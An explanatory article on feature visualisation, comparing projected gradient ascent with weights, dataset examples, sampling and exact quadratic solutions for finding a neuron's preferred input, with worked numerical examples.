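# Finding what a neuron responds to: projected gradient ascent compared with other feature-visualisation methods

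## What is a neuron's preferred input?

Feature visualisation is a family of techniques for finding what a neuron in a neural network responds to. These techniques compute an input, usually an image, that activates the neuron strongly. A person can then examine the input and guess the neuron's role.

The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, opens with this experiment. Hubel and Wiesel had to try pictures one by one. Anyone with access to an artificial network can instead calculate how each pixel affects a neuron. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan,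 Bengio and colleagues, 2009) used those calculations to search directly for an image that strongly activates the neuron, and named the method activation maximisation.

### Images, neurons and layers

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers, or vector, written $x$ below. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has one number per pixel, 784 in all. A colour picture has three per pixel, so an image of 227 by 227, the input size of a classifier that appears throughout the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, has 154,587. A neuron is a function that turns $x$ into a single number, $f(x)$. *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013) describes real neurons in the same way, with $f(x)$ as the average firing rate that a stimulus $x$ produces.

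The simplest artificial neuron multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias: $a = w \cdot x + b$. An activation function converts this sum, called the pre-activation, into the neuron's output. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons in later layers do the same to the outputs of the previous layer, so for a deep neuron, $f$ is a composition of many such steps.

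Convolutional networks, a common type for images, apply each small set of weights at every position in the picture. The grid of outputs from one set of weights is a channel, and a layer contains many channels. Pooling layers combine neighbouring responses into one number, for example by taking their maximum or average, and this choice affects which image a neuron prefers. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes, records that some researchers use "neuron" to mean a whole channel and others use it to mean one position within a channel. Below, it means one position within a channel.

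A neuron of this kind depends on only a patch of the image, its receptive field, which grows with depth. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule for calculating the field's size by working backwards from the neuron. If $r$ neighbouring positions matter in a layer's output, then $s \cdot r + (k - s)$ positions matter in its input, where $k$ is the width of the layer's window and $s$ is the distance the window moves between positions. For example, suppose a network has a convolution 3 wide, then pooling 2 wide, then another convolution 3 wide, and the window moves 1 position at a time in the convolutions and 2 in the pooling. Along each dimension, a neuron in the last layer depends on 3 pooled values, which depend on 6 positions in the first convolution's output, which depend on 8 pixels, so its receptive field is 8 by 8. However, Luo, Li and colleagues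 (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence on the neuron follows a bell-shaped distribution across this field, and that the effective region fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

"Receptive field" can also mean the pattern that drives the neuron. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, use it for the neuron's whole response function. It is safer to keep the region and the pattern separate, as the title of *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) does. Below, "receptive field" always means the region, and "preferred input" means the pattern.

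### The gradient and where it leads

Finding the pattern requires knowing which changes to an image raise the response. The gradient of $f$ at $x$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the response rises as that value increases. For a neuron that only computes $w \cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ for every image.

For deeper neurons, the gradient of the activation with respect to the image changes from image to image. Erhan and colleagues work out a two-layer case, in which a neuron adds up the weighted outputs of several sigmoid neurons below it. Each lower neuron contributes its weight pattern to the gradient, multiplied by the strength of its connection to the upper neuron and by the slope of its sigmoid at the current image. A lower neuron whose sigmoid has levelled off therefore contributes almost nothing, even if its connection is strong.

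Repeated small steps along the gradient lead, at best, to a local maximum, which is an image that no small change can improve, although a quite different image may activate the neuron more. DiMattina and Zhang describe a ridge-shaped response surface, where the neuron is tuned to one property of the stimulus but insensitive to another, so a continuous line of stimuli is equally good. They also describe a saddle, where the same stimulus is the best along one direction and the worst along another. The everyday idea of a single preferred input fits only a surface with one peak.

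### Why the input needs a limit

For example, a neuron might take two pixels as input, with weights of 3 and −4 and no bias. Pixel values are measured from mid-grey, so negative values are darker than mid-grey. The input (0.6, −0.8) produces a response of 5, and ten times that input, (6, −8), produces 50. The response keeps growing as the contrast increases, so no input produces the largest response.

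The usual remedy is to fix the norm of the input, $\|x\|$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the norm must equal $\rho$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality settles the matter in one line:

$$w \cdot x \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|x\| \;=\; \rho\,\|w\|,$$

with equality only when $x$ points in the same direction as $w$. The preferred input is $\rho\, w/\|w\|$, a rescaled copy of the weights. For the two-pixel neuron with $\rho = 1$ that is (0.6, −0.8). Putting everything into the first pixel gives a response of only 3, putting everything into the second gives 4, and splitting the contrast equally gives about 4.95. Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016), in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, derive the same formula for every neuron in a network's first hidden layer. For later layers they note that a formula is hard to come by, because of the activation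 functions in between, and this is why people search.

Nonlinear neurons need a limit too. Many cells in the visual, auditory and touch systems fire faster as contrast rises, as DiMattina and Zhang point out. They also describe a theorem about layered networks. If every activation function is increasing, no layer is larger than the one before it, and the weight matrices are non-degenerate, then the gradient never vanishes. The best stimulus must then lie on the boundary of whatever set the experimenter allows. (ReLU networks fall outside the theorem, because a ReLU is flat below zero.)

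The preferred input therefore depends on the choice of boundary. If each pixel can range from −1 to 1 and the norm is not fixed, the two-pixel neuron prefers (1, −1), with a response of 7. That image shows the sign of each weight but not that the second weight is larger in magnitude. Physiologists sometimes fix the contrast instead. Berkes and Wiskott explain that this can change the result, because a striped pattern grows fainter as it spreads over a larger area at fixed norm but not at fixed contrast.

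Even the value of the norm can matter. Berkes and Wiskott show that, for neurons whose response combines a linear term with a quadratic one, the linear term determines the preferred input when the norm is small and the quadratic term does when it is large. For example, if a neuron computes $2x_1 + x_2^2$, its preferred input lies entirely in the first pixel for any norm up to 1. At a norm of 10, the preferred input is (1, 9.95) or equally (1, −9.95), almost entirely in the second pixel. Two researchers, one using only small inputs and the other only large ones, would therefore disagree about what this neuron responds to without either making a mathematical error. Berkes and Wiskott usually choose the average norm of the real inputs, so that the result is comparable in size to what the neuron normally receives. Erhan and colleagues do the same.

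Some authors subtract a penalty for the input's size instead of fixing it. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* maximises $f(x) - \lambda\|x\|$, on the grounds that only the input's direction matters. But for the two-pixel neuron, whose weights have norm 5, the input can grow without limit and keep raising the score if $\lambda$ is below 5, and a blank grey image scores highest if $\lambda$ is above 5. Penalising the *squared* norm instead makes the best input a finite multiple of $w$.

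### Which number to maximise

"Activate the neuron" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify which number to maximise. Erhan and colleagues specify in a footnote that they mean the pre-activation, the sum before the activation function. With a sigmoid, either choice gives the same answer because a larger sum always produces a larger output. Paria and colleagues observe that with a ReLU there can be several solutions. This happens when the output is zero for every allowed image. If the two-pixel neuron has a bias of −6, its pre-activation never exceeds −1 for images of norm 1, so they all produce an output of zero. The pre-activation is still largest at (0.6, −0.8).

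In a convolutional network, one must also choose whether to target a neuron at a single position or a whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal *Distill*, describes both options and uses whole channels for most of its images. The gradient for a single position is zero outside that neuron's receptive field, so the pattern appears once. With a whole-channel target, the pattern adds to the total wherever it occurs, so the image tends to fill up with copies. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, have no convolutional channels, so *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats each hidden dimension, combined across all the patches, as the equivalent.

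The choice is most contentious at the end of a classifier. The network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A class's softmax probability can rise without any new evidence for that class, because it also depends on the scores of the other classes. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score falls to −5, the probability of the first rises to 0.999. For this reason, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the logit, which is the class's score before softmax. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but suggests a different explanation, that softmax is harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" will probably also excite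 the neuron for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and might excite it more than the hartebeest neuron. They favour softmax where the aim is an image that activates only one of these neurons. The two methods can therefore produce different images even when both searches succeed, because a logit image contains whatever counts as evidence for a hartebeest, while a probability image contains whatever separates a hartebeest from the other classes.

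### Four descriptions that people confuse

The synthesised preferred input is one of four common ways to describe what a neuron responds to. These descriptions can differ, even for the two-pixel neuron.

- The weights are the neuron's connections to the layer below. In the first layer they match the preferred input at fixed norm. Further up, they attach to the outputs of other neurons, and, as *Visualizing Weights* explains, one has to know what those neurons represent before the numbers mean much.
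- The top dataset examples are the real images that activate the neuron most, and they can only be as good as the collection. If it holds just (0.9, 0.1), (−0.5, −0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), the first wins with a response of 2.3, even though its second pixel is brighter than grey and brightness there *lowers* the response.
- The synthesised preferred input comes from a search under a constraint, and it can be unlike anything the neuron normally receives. Berkes and Wiskott suggest a warning sign: a response to the preferred input far above the neuron's usual range.
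- A tuning curve plots the response against one changing property of the stimulus, a definition that Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, gives for biological neurons and that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* carries over to artificial ones. Its shape depends on the property. Brightening only the first pixel of the two-pixel neuron gives a straight line with no peak, while rotating an input of norm 1 through every direction gives a smooth hump with its top at (0.6, −0.8).

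With real photographs, it can also be unclear which part of the image a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be responsible. Looking at more pictures only partly helps, because someone must then decide how many to keep and what they have in common, a problem Erhan and colleagues raised in 2009. The advantage of a synthesised image is that the search adds things because they raise the response, not because they happen to appear alongside something that does. Its weakness is that one image carries little information about the range of inputs a neuron tolerates, as Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* points out.

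Careful studies therefore combine several of these methods. *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons that detect curves, uses feature visualisation and a second technique to argue that curves cause the response. It uses artificial test images to establish that the curve's radius and colour hardly matter, and sorts real images to check that the neurons have no second, unrelated function.

Any synthesised image raises three questions. Would a different search method have found the same image? How much of the image comes from the network's architecture and would appear even without training? What test could show that the neuron is selective for the pattern a person sees in the image?

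## How does projected gradient ascent find the preferred input, and how reliably?

Projected gradient ascent is the simplest way to search for a neuron's preferred input. It repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest, rescaling it to the allowed norm after each change. The procedure doesn't favour natural-looking images, so any structure in the result comes from the network, the constraint or the starting point.

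### The steps

1. Draw a random image and scale it to norm $\rho$.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation at the current image.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step size $\eta$ and add it to the image.
4. Divide the result by its norm and multiply by $\rho$.
5. Return to step 2, or stop if the activation has almost ceased to rise.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 amounts to a single formula:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \rho\,\frac{x + \eta\,\nabla f(x)}{\|x + \eta\,\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

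The images of norm $\rho$ form a sphere around the blank grey image, or a circle if there are only two pixels. A step along the gradient usually takes the image off this sphere, and rescaling puts it back. This rescaling is the "projection" in the method's name. *Line-Search Algorithms on Manifolds* (2007), a textbook chapter on optimisation over curved surfaces, notes that dividing by the norm gives the point on the sphere nearest to where the step landed.

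For example, suppose a neuron takes two pixels, $a$ and $b$, as input and computes $f = \tfrac12(3a^2 + b^2)$, and the image's norm must equal 1. The gradient is $(3a, b)$. At the starting image (0.6, 0.8), the activation is 0.86 and the gradient is (1.8, 0.8). A step of size 1 leads to (2.4, 1.6), whose norm is 2.88, and rescaling gives (0.832, 0.555). The activation there is 1.19. Further steps of the same size approach the maximum of 1.5 at (1, 0).

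| Steps taken | Image | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.800) | 0.86 |
| 1 | (0.832, 0.555) | 1.19 |
| 2 | (0.949, 0.316) | 1.40 |
| 3 | (0.986, 0.164) | 1.47 |
| 4 | (0.997, 0.083) | 1.49 |

The step size needs more care when some patterns suppress the neuron. For example, if $f = \tfrac12(a^2 - 3b^2)$, contrast in the second pixel lowers the response. From (0.6, 0.8), a step of size 1 leads to (1.2, −1.6), and rescaling gives (0.6, −0.8). The activation is −0.78 at both images, and the search alternates between them forever. Larger steps drive the search towards (0, 1) and (0, −1), where the response is lowest. A step of size 0.5 gives (0.914, −0.406) after rescaling and raises the activation to 0.17.

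A line search picks the step size automatically. The textbook chapter describes a common version, Armijo's backtracking rule, which starts with a large step and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the activation rises by at least a set fraction of the increase predicted from the slope. In the example, halving the step once is enough. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) combined projected gradient steps with a line search to find the preferred image of a neuron that responds to faces. Erhan and colleagues did not use a line search, since a single fixed step size worked for all the neurons in a layer.

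### What holds when the search stops

The search stops moving when a step changes only the length of the image and not its direction, because the rescaling then undoes the step completely. This happens when the gradient is parallel to the image:

$$\nabla f(x) = \lambda x \quad\text{for some number } \lambda.$$

Every maximum on the sphere must satisfy this condition. A small change that preserves the norm is perpendicular to the image, since a change along the image would make it longer or shorter. If the gradient had a part perpendicular to the image, a small move in that direction would raise the activation at the same norm, so the image would not be a maximum. For a neuron that computes $w \cdot x$, the gradient is always $w$, so the condition gives the rescaled weights.

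However, minima and saddles also satisfy the condition. For $\tfrac12(3a^2 + b^2)$, it holds at (±1, 0), where $\lambda = 3$ and the activation is 1.5, and at (0, ±1), where $\lambda = 1$ and the activation is 0.5, the lowest on the circle. A search that starts exactly at (0, 1) stays there, but a random start almost never lands on that point.

False peaks are a more serious problem because the search climbs them. With an added linear term, the same neuron computes $\tfrac12(3a^2 + b^2) + \tfrac12 a$. The best image is now (1, 0), with an activation of 2. At (−1, 0) the activation is only 1, yet every small change that preserves the norm lowers it. Projected gradient ascent ends at (−1, 0) from any start whose first pixel is below −0.25, and those starts make up 42% of the circle.

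The linear term causes the false peaks here (local optima that are not global). Song, Liu and Xia (2021) proved that for a purely quadratic function under a single quadratic constraint, such as a fixed norm, every local optimum is also global. They also note that a linear term can add at most one false peak when the allowed images fill a ball. This limit does not apply to deep networks.

### The link to power iteration

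For purely quadratic neurons, projected gradient ascent is an old algorithm from linear algebra. Write the neuron as $f(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top H x$, where $H$ is a symmetric matrix of coefficients. The gradient is $Hx$, so each step multiplies the image by the same matrix, $I + \eta H$, and then rescales it. Repeated multiplication and rescaling is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's top eigenvector. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor.)

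Projected gradient ascent works because each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the image's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\mu_i$ by $1 + \eta\mu_i$. With suitable steps, the component with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates. For $\tfrac12(3a^2 + b^2)$ the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. With steps of size 1, the first pixel quadruples while the second doubles, so the ratio $b/a$ halves each time, from 4/3 to 2/3 to 1/3. With steps of size 0.1, the ratio shrinks by only 15% each time, while very large steps would cut it to about a third.

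Journée, Nesterov and colleagues (2008), in *Generalized power method for sparse principal component analysis*, study that limit of very large steps, in which the rescaled gradient simply replaces the image. They show that the activation can never fall from one step to the next if $f$ is convex, which means that its graph never dips below any of its tangents. The proof is short. By convexity,

$$f(x_{\text{new}}) \ge f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(x_{\text{new}} - x),$$

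and the rescaled gradient is exactly the image of norm $\rho$ that makes the last term as large as possible. That term is therefore at least zero.

Journée and colleagues guarantee only that the search approaches images satisfying the gradient condition, and they point out that a search started at a local minimum stays there. The guarantee also assumes that the neuron's response is convex in the image, which is not true of many neurons. A ReLU neuron's response is convex if every weight above the first layer is non-negative, but negative weights, through which one neuron inhibits another, usually break this.

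If the activation is quadratic but not convex, adding $\tfrac{\omega}{2}\|x\|^2$ with a large enough $\omega$ makes it convex. The added term is constant on the sphere, so it doesn't change which image is best. The gradient becomes $\nabla f(x) + \omega x$, and rescaling it gives the same image as an ordinary projected step of size $1/\omega$. For $\tfrac12(a^2 - 3b^2)$, an $\omega$ of 3 is enough, so steps of size 1/3 or smaller never lower the activation, which explains why they are safe where a step of size 1 got stuck.

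### An exact answer for quadratic neurons

Berkes and Wiskott found a way to compute the preferred input of a quadratic neuron without climbing at all, even if the neuron has a linear term. Their method provides a known answer against which to check gradient ascent. The neuron computes

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 x^\top H x + w \cdot x + c,$$

and the gradient condition becomes $Hx + w = \lambda x$, which rearranges to $x = (\lambda I - H)^{-1} w$. Once $\lambda$ is known, so is the image. It remains to find the right $\lambda$.

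The value of $\lambda$ also separates the true maximum from false ones. Suppose $x$ satisfies the gradient condition and $y$ is any other image of the same norm. A few lines of algebra give

$$f(y) = f(x) - \tfrac12 (y-x)^\top(\lambda I - H)(y-x).$$

If $\lambda$ is at least as large as $\mu_1$, the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the subtracted term cannot be negative, so no image with the same norm as $x$ gives a larger response. Berkes and Wiskott cite a theorem for the converse, that the image with the largest response always has $\lambda \ge \mu_1$.

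They then search over $\lambda$ alone. The squared norm of the image is

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{(v_i \cdot w)^2}{(\lambda - \mu_i)^2},$$

where the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $H$, each of length 1. Above $\mu_1$ this falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, and the $\lambda$ they need is at most $\mu_1 + \|w\|/\rho$. They can therefore use bisection: try the middle of the interval, keep the upper half if the norm is too large and the lower half if it is too small, and repeat.

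For $\tfrac12(3a^2 + b^2) + \tfrac12 a$ at norm 1, the interval for $\lambda$ runs from 3 to 3.5. Setting the norm, $0.5/(\lambda - 3)$, to 1 gives $\lambda = 3.5$ and the image (1, 0). At the false peak (−1, 0), $\lambda$ is 2.5, which is below the largest eigenvalue, 3. The same check works after gradient ascent on any quadratic neuron, by computing $\lambda = x \cdot \nabla f(x)/\rho^2$ at the final image and comparing it with the largest eigenvalue.

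Bisection needs an extra step when $w$ has no component along the top eigenvector, as in the neuron $2x_1 + x_2^2$. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, so $\lambda$ must be at least 2, and the formula gives an input of norm $2/\lambda$, which cannot exceed 1. To reach norm 10, we set $\lambda = 2$, which fixes the first pixel at 1, and add the top eigenvector in either direction, scaled to bring the total norm to 10. This gives the two preferred inputs described earlier.

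The same distinction determines where gradient ascent should start. *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization* (2020) shows that searches converge to the global optimum if they start along the linear term $w$ and take steps no larger than 1 divided by the largest absolute eigenvalue. For most quadratic neurons, starting from a rescaled copy of $w$ is therefore better than starting from noise. The neuron $2x_1 + x_2^2$ is an exception. A search from its rescaled $w$, (10, 0), never moves because the gradient there has no second component, so the activation stays at 20 when 101 is possible.

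A random start avoids this problem but can still miss the best image. *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (Song, Xia and Zheng, 2022) describes a proposal to run the search twice, from zero and from a random point, and keep the better result. It also constructs a two-dimensional example in which random starts often fail. With the signs reversed to make this a maximisation problem, the best image is (0.687, −0.726), with an activation of 15.5, and there is a saddle at (−0.385, −0.923), with an activation of 13.7. All searches from 200 random starts ended at one of these two points, and the starts that led to the saddle filled a whole region of the disc.

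A search can end at a saddle so often because the saddle in this example is a shoulder along the circle. The activation rises towards it, levels off, and then rises again on the far side. A search that arrives from below slows down as the slope approaches zero and never gets past the saddle. A stopping rule based on small improvements would end the search there and return that point as the result.

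In a second example, Song and colleagues make the difference in activation between a false peak and the true one as small as they like, although the two images differ in the sign of their second pixel. Similar activations after several restarts are therefore weak evidence that the images are similar, so one has to compare the images too.

### How far the image can change

Berkes and Wiskott use the same quadratic formula to work out which changes to the preferred input the neuron tolerates. At a maximum, the response falls in every direction, except in special cases with ties. An ordinary image lies on a whole surface of images that produce the same response, most of which have no simple interpretation. Berkes and Wiskott therefore look for the directions in which the response falls least as the image moves away from the maximum.

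The movement has to follow the sphere, or the norm would change. They use great circles, the straightest paths available. If $u$ is a direction of length 1 perpendicular to the preferred input, the curvature of the response along the great circle is

$$u^\top H u - \lambda.$$

The curvature is never positive at the maximum, and where it is close to zero, the response hardly falls. To find the flattest directions, Berkes and Wiskott restrict $H$ to the directions perpendicular to the preferred input and compute its eigenvectors there. For $\tfrac12(3a^2 + b^2)$ at (1, 0), only one direction remains, and its curvature is $1 - 3 = -2$.

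Berkes and Wiskott applied the method to 50 quadratic neurons trained on 16 by 16 windows moving across natural images. Nearly all the preferred inputs were Gabor patterns, striped patches that fade towards their edges. These resemble the preferred patterns of cells in the primary visual cortex. To display an invariance, they moved the preferred input along its great circle until the response fell below 80% of the maximum or the angle reached 90 degrees. One neuron still gave 99.6% of its maximum response at 90 degrees along a direction that shifted the stripes sideways. Along a direction that rotated the stripes, its response fell below 80% at 55 degrees.

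This neuron's two largest eigenvalues are 6.56 and 6.54, and the matching eigenvectors are Gabor patterns whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. When the top two eigenvalues are this close, the result of gradient ascent depends on the starting point. Even with the very large steps of pure power iteration, the share of the weaker pattern relative to the stronger would take more than 200 steps to halve, and the activation would hardly change during those steps. A search that stops when the activation levels off would therefore return stripes in a position set by the random start.

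To estimate how many such directions to expect by chance, Berkes and Wiskott generated random quadratic neurons whose output on the same images had the same mean and variance, and collected 50,000 curvatures from them. Of the invariances in their trained neurons, 28% were flatter than the 95% limit from the random ones, and 46 of the 50 neurons had at least three that flat. Invariance to shifting the stripes met this criterion in every neuron. The test treats each direction separately, so it cannot establish that a particular combination of invariances is unusual.

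Looking at an invariant direction on its own can be misleading. In one of their examples, the direction looks unstructured, but adding it to the preferred input bends the stripes into a curve. They criticise earlier studies that dismissed such directions as noise.

The approach extends to other networks. A group at Stanford ran the search first, then measured the second derivatives of the activation at the resulting image and approximated the activation as quadratic near it. In a one-layer network they had trained on small greyscale photographs, one neuron's response changed little when its preferred image was shifted, rotated or rescaled. Its response fell fastest when the two edges of its preferred bar rotated in opposite directions. Neurons with random weights sometimes had similar striped preferred inputs, but their invariances were usually messy. The quadratic approximation holds only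 near the maximum, so large movements along the great circle illustrate the neuron's invariances but don't measure them.

### What the choice of constraint changes

The rescaling step enforces a fixed norm. Other constraints need a different way back to the allowed images.

If the norm may be anything up to $\rho$, the allowed images fill a ball, and the algorithm rescales the image only when a step has carried it outside. For convex neurons, using the ball instead of the sphere makes no difference, since Journée and colleagues note that the maxima of a convex function lie on the ball's surface. It can matter a great deal for neurons tuned to a moderate contrast. Suppose a neuron computes $2a - 2a^2 - \tfrac12 b^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the values of two pixels. Its best image in the ball of radius 1 is (0.5, 0), with a response of 0.5. On the sphere of norm 1, the best images are (0.67,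 0.75) and (0.67, −0.75), with a response of 0.17. The second pixel is larger in magnitude in these images, although it suppresses the neuron, because the image must have norm 1 and the first pixel is already past its best value.

The value of $\lambda$ is a warning sign here too. It is −1 at both images on the sphere, so the gradient points inwards and reducing the contrast would raise the response. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that an interior maximum can replace the one on the sphere if it lies in a region that real inputs often reach.

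When each pixel has its own limits, the projection step clips instead of rescaling, moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. At a solution, each pixel either sits at a limit, with the gradient pushing it outwards, or has a gradient of zero. For a linear neuron, every pixel with a nonzero weight therefore ends up at a limit. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels of digit images between 0 and 1 and got worse pictures. They argued that the aim is to find a filter-like pattern, which need not be a valid image.

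In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) found the exact optimum for each neuron, the image that activates it most when pixel values are limited to a fixed range. Their network had three hidden layers of eight ReLU neurons and classified handwritten digits with 93% accuracy. They gave each ReLU a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is active. Fixing all these variables makes the network linear, so a solver can search over their combinations and rule out most of them by computing bounds. The solver found each neuron's image within a second. The examples they show have no recognisable visual pattern.

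This is useful evidence because these images are provably optimal, whereas noise from gradient ascent could always be due to a failed search. But pixel limits are partly responsible for the noise. For a neuron in the third layer, with 16 ReLUs below it, there is always an optimal image in which at least 768 of the 784 pixels are fully black or fully white. A pixel goes to an extreme even if it influences the neuron only very weakly. The images might have looked different at a fixed norm, which Fischetti and Jo did not test. Their method also scales badly, taking an hour or more on somewhat larger digit networks.

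Whitening changes the constraint less obviously. It is a linear transformation that makes the input values uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Fixing the norm of the whitened image limits how unusual the image is relative to the dataset. Contrast between neighbouring pixels then increases the norm much more than an overall brightness change of the same size, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar.

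Journée and colleagues give the update for any norm of the form $\sqrt{x^\top G x}$, which is to multiply the gradient by $G^{-1}$ before rescaling. If the norm is taken after whitening, $G^{-1}$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels. Suppose a neuron has weights of 3 and −4 on two pixels, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. At fixed pixel norm it prefers the direction (3, −4), with the first pixel bright and the second dark. At fixed whitened norm it prefers the direction (−0.2, −1.6), with both pixels dark. Brightening the first pixel still raises the response, but images with one pixel bright and the other dark are so rare in this dataset that the constraint nearly rules them out. A published preferred input is therefore hard to interpret without knowing in which space the norm was fixed.

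### Nine random starts

Erhan and colleagues ran an early test of whether the search is reliable in deep networks. They used a deep belief network, which is a stack of probabilistic layers that can also generate images, and a stack of denoising autoencoders, which are layers that learn to reconstruct an input from a corrupted copy. They trained both on 2.5 million distorted versions of the handwritten digits in MNIST (28 by 28 pixels) and on 100,000 whitened patches of natural images (12 by 12 pixels).

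"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" applies projected gradient ascent to neurons in the second and third layers. For each neuron, the procedure starts from a random image with every pixel between 0 and 1, follows the gradient to increase the neuron's activation, and rescales the image to the average norm of the training images after each step. It is repeated from nine random starts, and the image with the highest activation is kept. Most starts led to roughly the same image, and the highest activations were close together. This was surprising because a third-layer neuron's response is a highly non-convex function of the image. The paper concludes that either the runs were consistently lucky or the responses of neurons in these networks tend to have a single dominant peak.

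Some third-layer images from the digit networks resembled distorted digits. In the networks trained on natural patches, the search found stripes in the deep belief network's second layer and corners in the autoencoders' second and third layers. The deep belief network's first-layer weights had looked unpromising, so anyone who judged it by those alone might have dismissed it.

Nine starts are enough to reveal a common false peak. If 42% of starts lead to the wrong image, as in the two-pixel example above, the chance that all nine do is about 1 in 2,500. Nine starts are more likely to miss a narrow peak. If only 5% of starts lead to a better image, the chance that all nine miss it is 63%.

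The random starts were also closer together than directions drawn evenly from the whole sphere. Because all their pixel values were positive, the angle between two starts is about 41 degrees for images with hundreds of pixels, while two directions drawn evenly from the sphere are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. The agreement between the nine runs is therefore evidence that the search reaches the same image from a large region of the sphere, but weaker evidence that there is no other peak elsewhere.

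When Erhan and colleagues switched to natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged to a single image. They don't report how often it failed. They explain that digits and tiny patches are simple kinds of data, while larger patches are too varied for a higher-layer neuron to have a simple description. The number of pixels alone cannot be the cause, because the search worked on digits, which have 784 pixels, and a 20 by 20 patch has only 400.

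### Sampling and combining filters

Erhan and colleagues compared gradient ascent with two other ways of visualising what a neuron responds to. In the first, they fixed one neuron of the deep belief network in its "on" state and averaged the images the network then generated. In the second, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2008, Erhan's team added up the weight patterns of the layer below, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to the neuron. They included only the 100 strongest connections, a number they chose by eye.

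The three methods gave related but different images. For digit networks, the averaged samples nearly always looked like a digit or two digits superimposed. The combined filters seemed to contain only parts of the patterns found by gradient ascent, which also produced sharper images. Erhan and colleagues preferred gradient ascent but acknowledged having no objective measure for the comparison.

The combined filters are close to a single step of gradient ascent. The gradient of a second-layer neuron is the same sum with the sigmoid slopes as extra factors. If none of the sigmoids has levelled off, the slopes are similar and the gradient points in roughly the same direction as the combined filters. At a blank grey image with no biases, the slopes are all 1/4, and the directions differ only because the combined filters leave out weak connections. Later steps of the search account for which sigmoids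 have levelled off, but the combined filters do not.

The link to sampling comes from Bayes' rule. If $h$ stands for the neuron, then

$$p(h = 1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h = 1)\,p(h = 1)}{p(x)}.$$

Gradient ascent searches for the image that maximises the left-hand side, while sampling draws images from $p(x \mid h = 1)$. If nearly all the samples are copies of one image, both methods find it. Otherwise they can find different images, because sampling doesn't divide by $p(x)$. Suppose image A makes up 60% of the samples and 50% of all images, while image B makes up 40% of the samples and only 10% of all images. Sampling produces A more often, but gradient ascent would find B, because B is four times as common when the neuron is on as it is overall, while A is only 1.2 times as common.

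This fits what Erhan and colleagues saw. The samples looked like whole training images, because a generated digit also contains what the other neurons contribute. Gradient ascent produced what looked like parts of images, which they suggest may show more accurately what the individual neuron does. On the 20 by 20 patches, the samples also fell into many different groups, and their average was no longer interpretable.

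### Does the image activate other neurons too?

A neuron can respond strongly to an image that isn't specific to it. For example, if two neurons have weights (3, −4) and (4, −3), the preferred input of the first, (0.6, −0.8), produces a response of 5 in that neuron and 4.8 in the other, so the image hardly distinguishes between them.

Erhan and colleagues tested whether the image they had computed for each neuron was specific to that neuron. They recorded every neuron's response to every image in a matrix, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. They normalised the columns so that neurons that respond to very many patterns would not dominate. The strongest values lay on the diagonal, which held each neuron's response to its own image, and they concluded that the images were mostly specific to their neurons.

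The test takes little compute and catches a real failure, but it has a narrow scope. Normalising the columns hides the neurons that respond to almost everything, which are the ones whose preferred inputs explain least. The comparison also includes only synthetic images, so it doesn't test whether a neuron responds as strongly to some quite different photograph.

### Restarts in later work

Later researchers have mostly treated restarts as a precaution. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, also fixed the norm at the average of their data. Their search method uses no gradients, but the function it searches has the same local peaks. They ran it twice per neuron from random starts. They stated that no optimisation method can guarantee finding the best image, but considered a good local peak informative enough.

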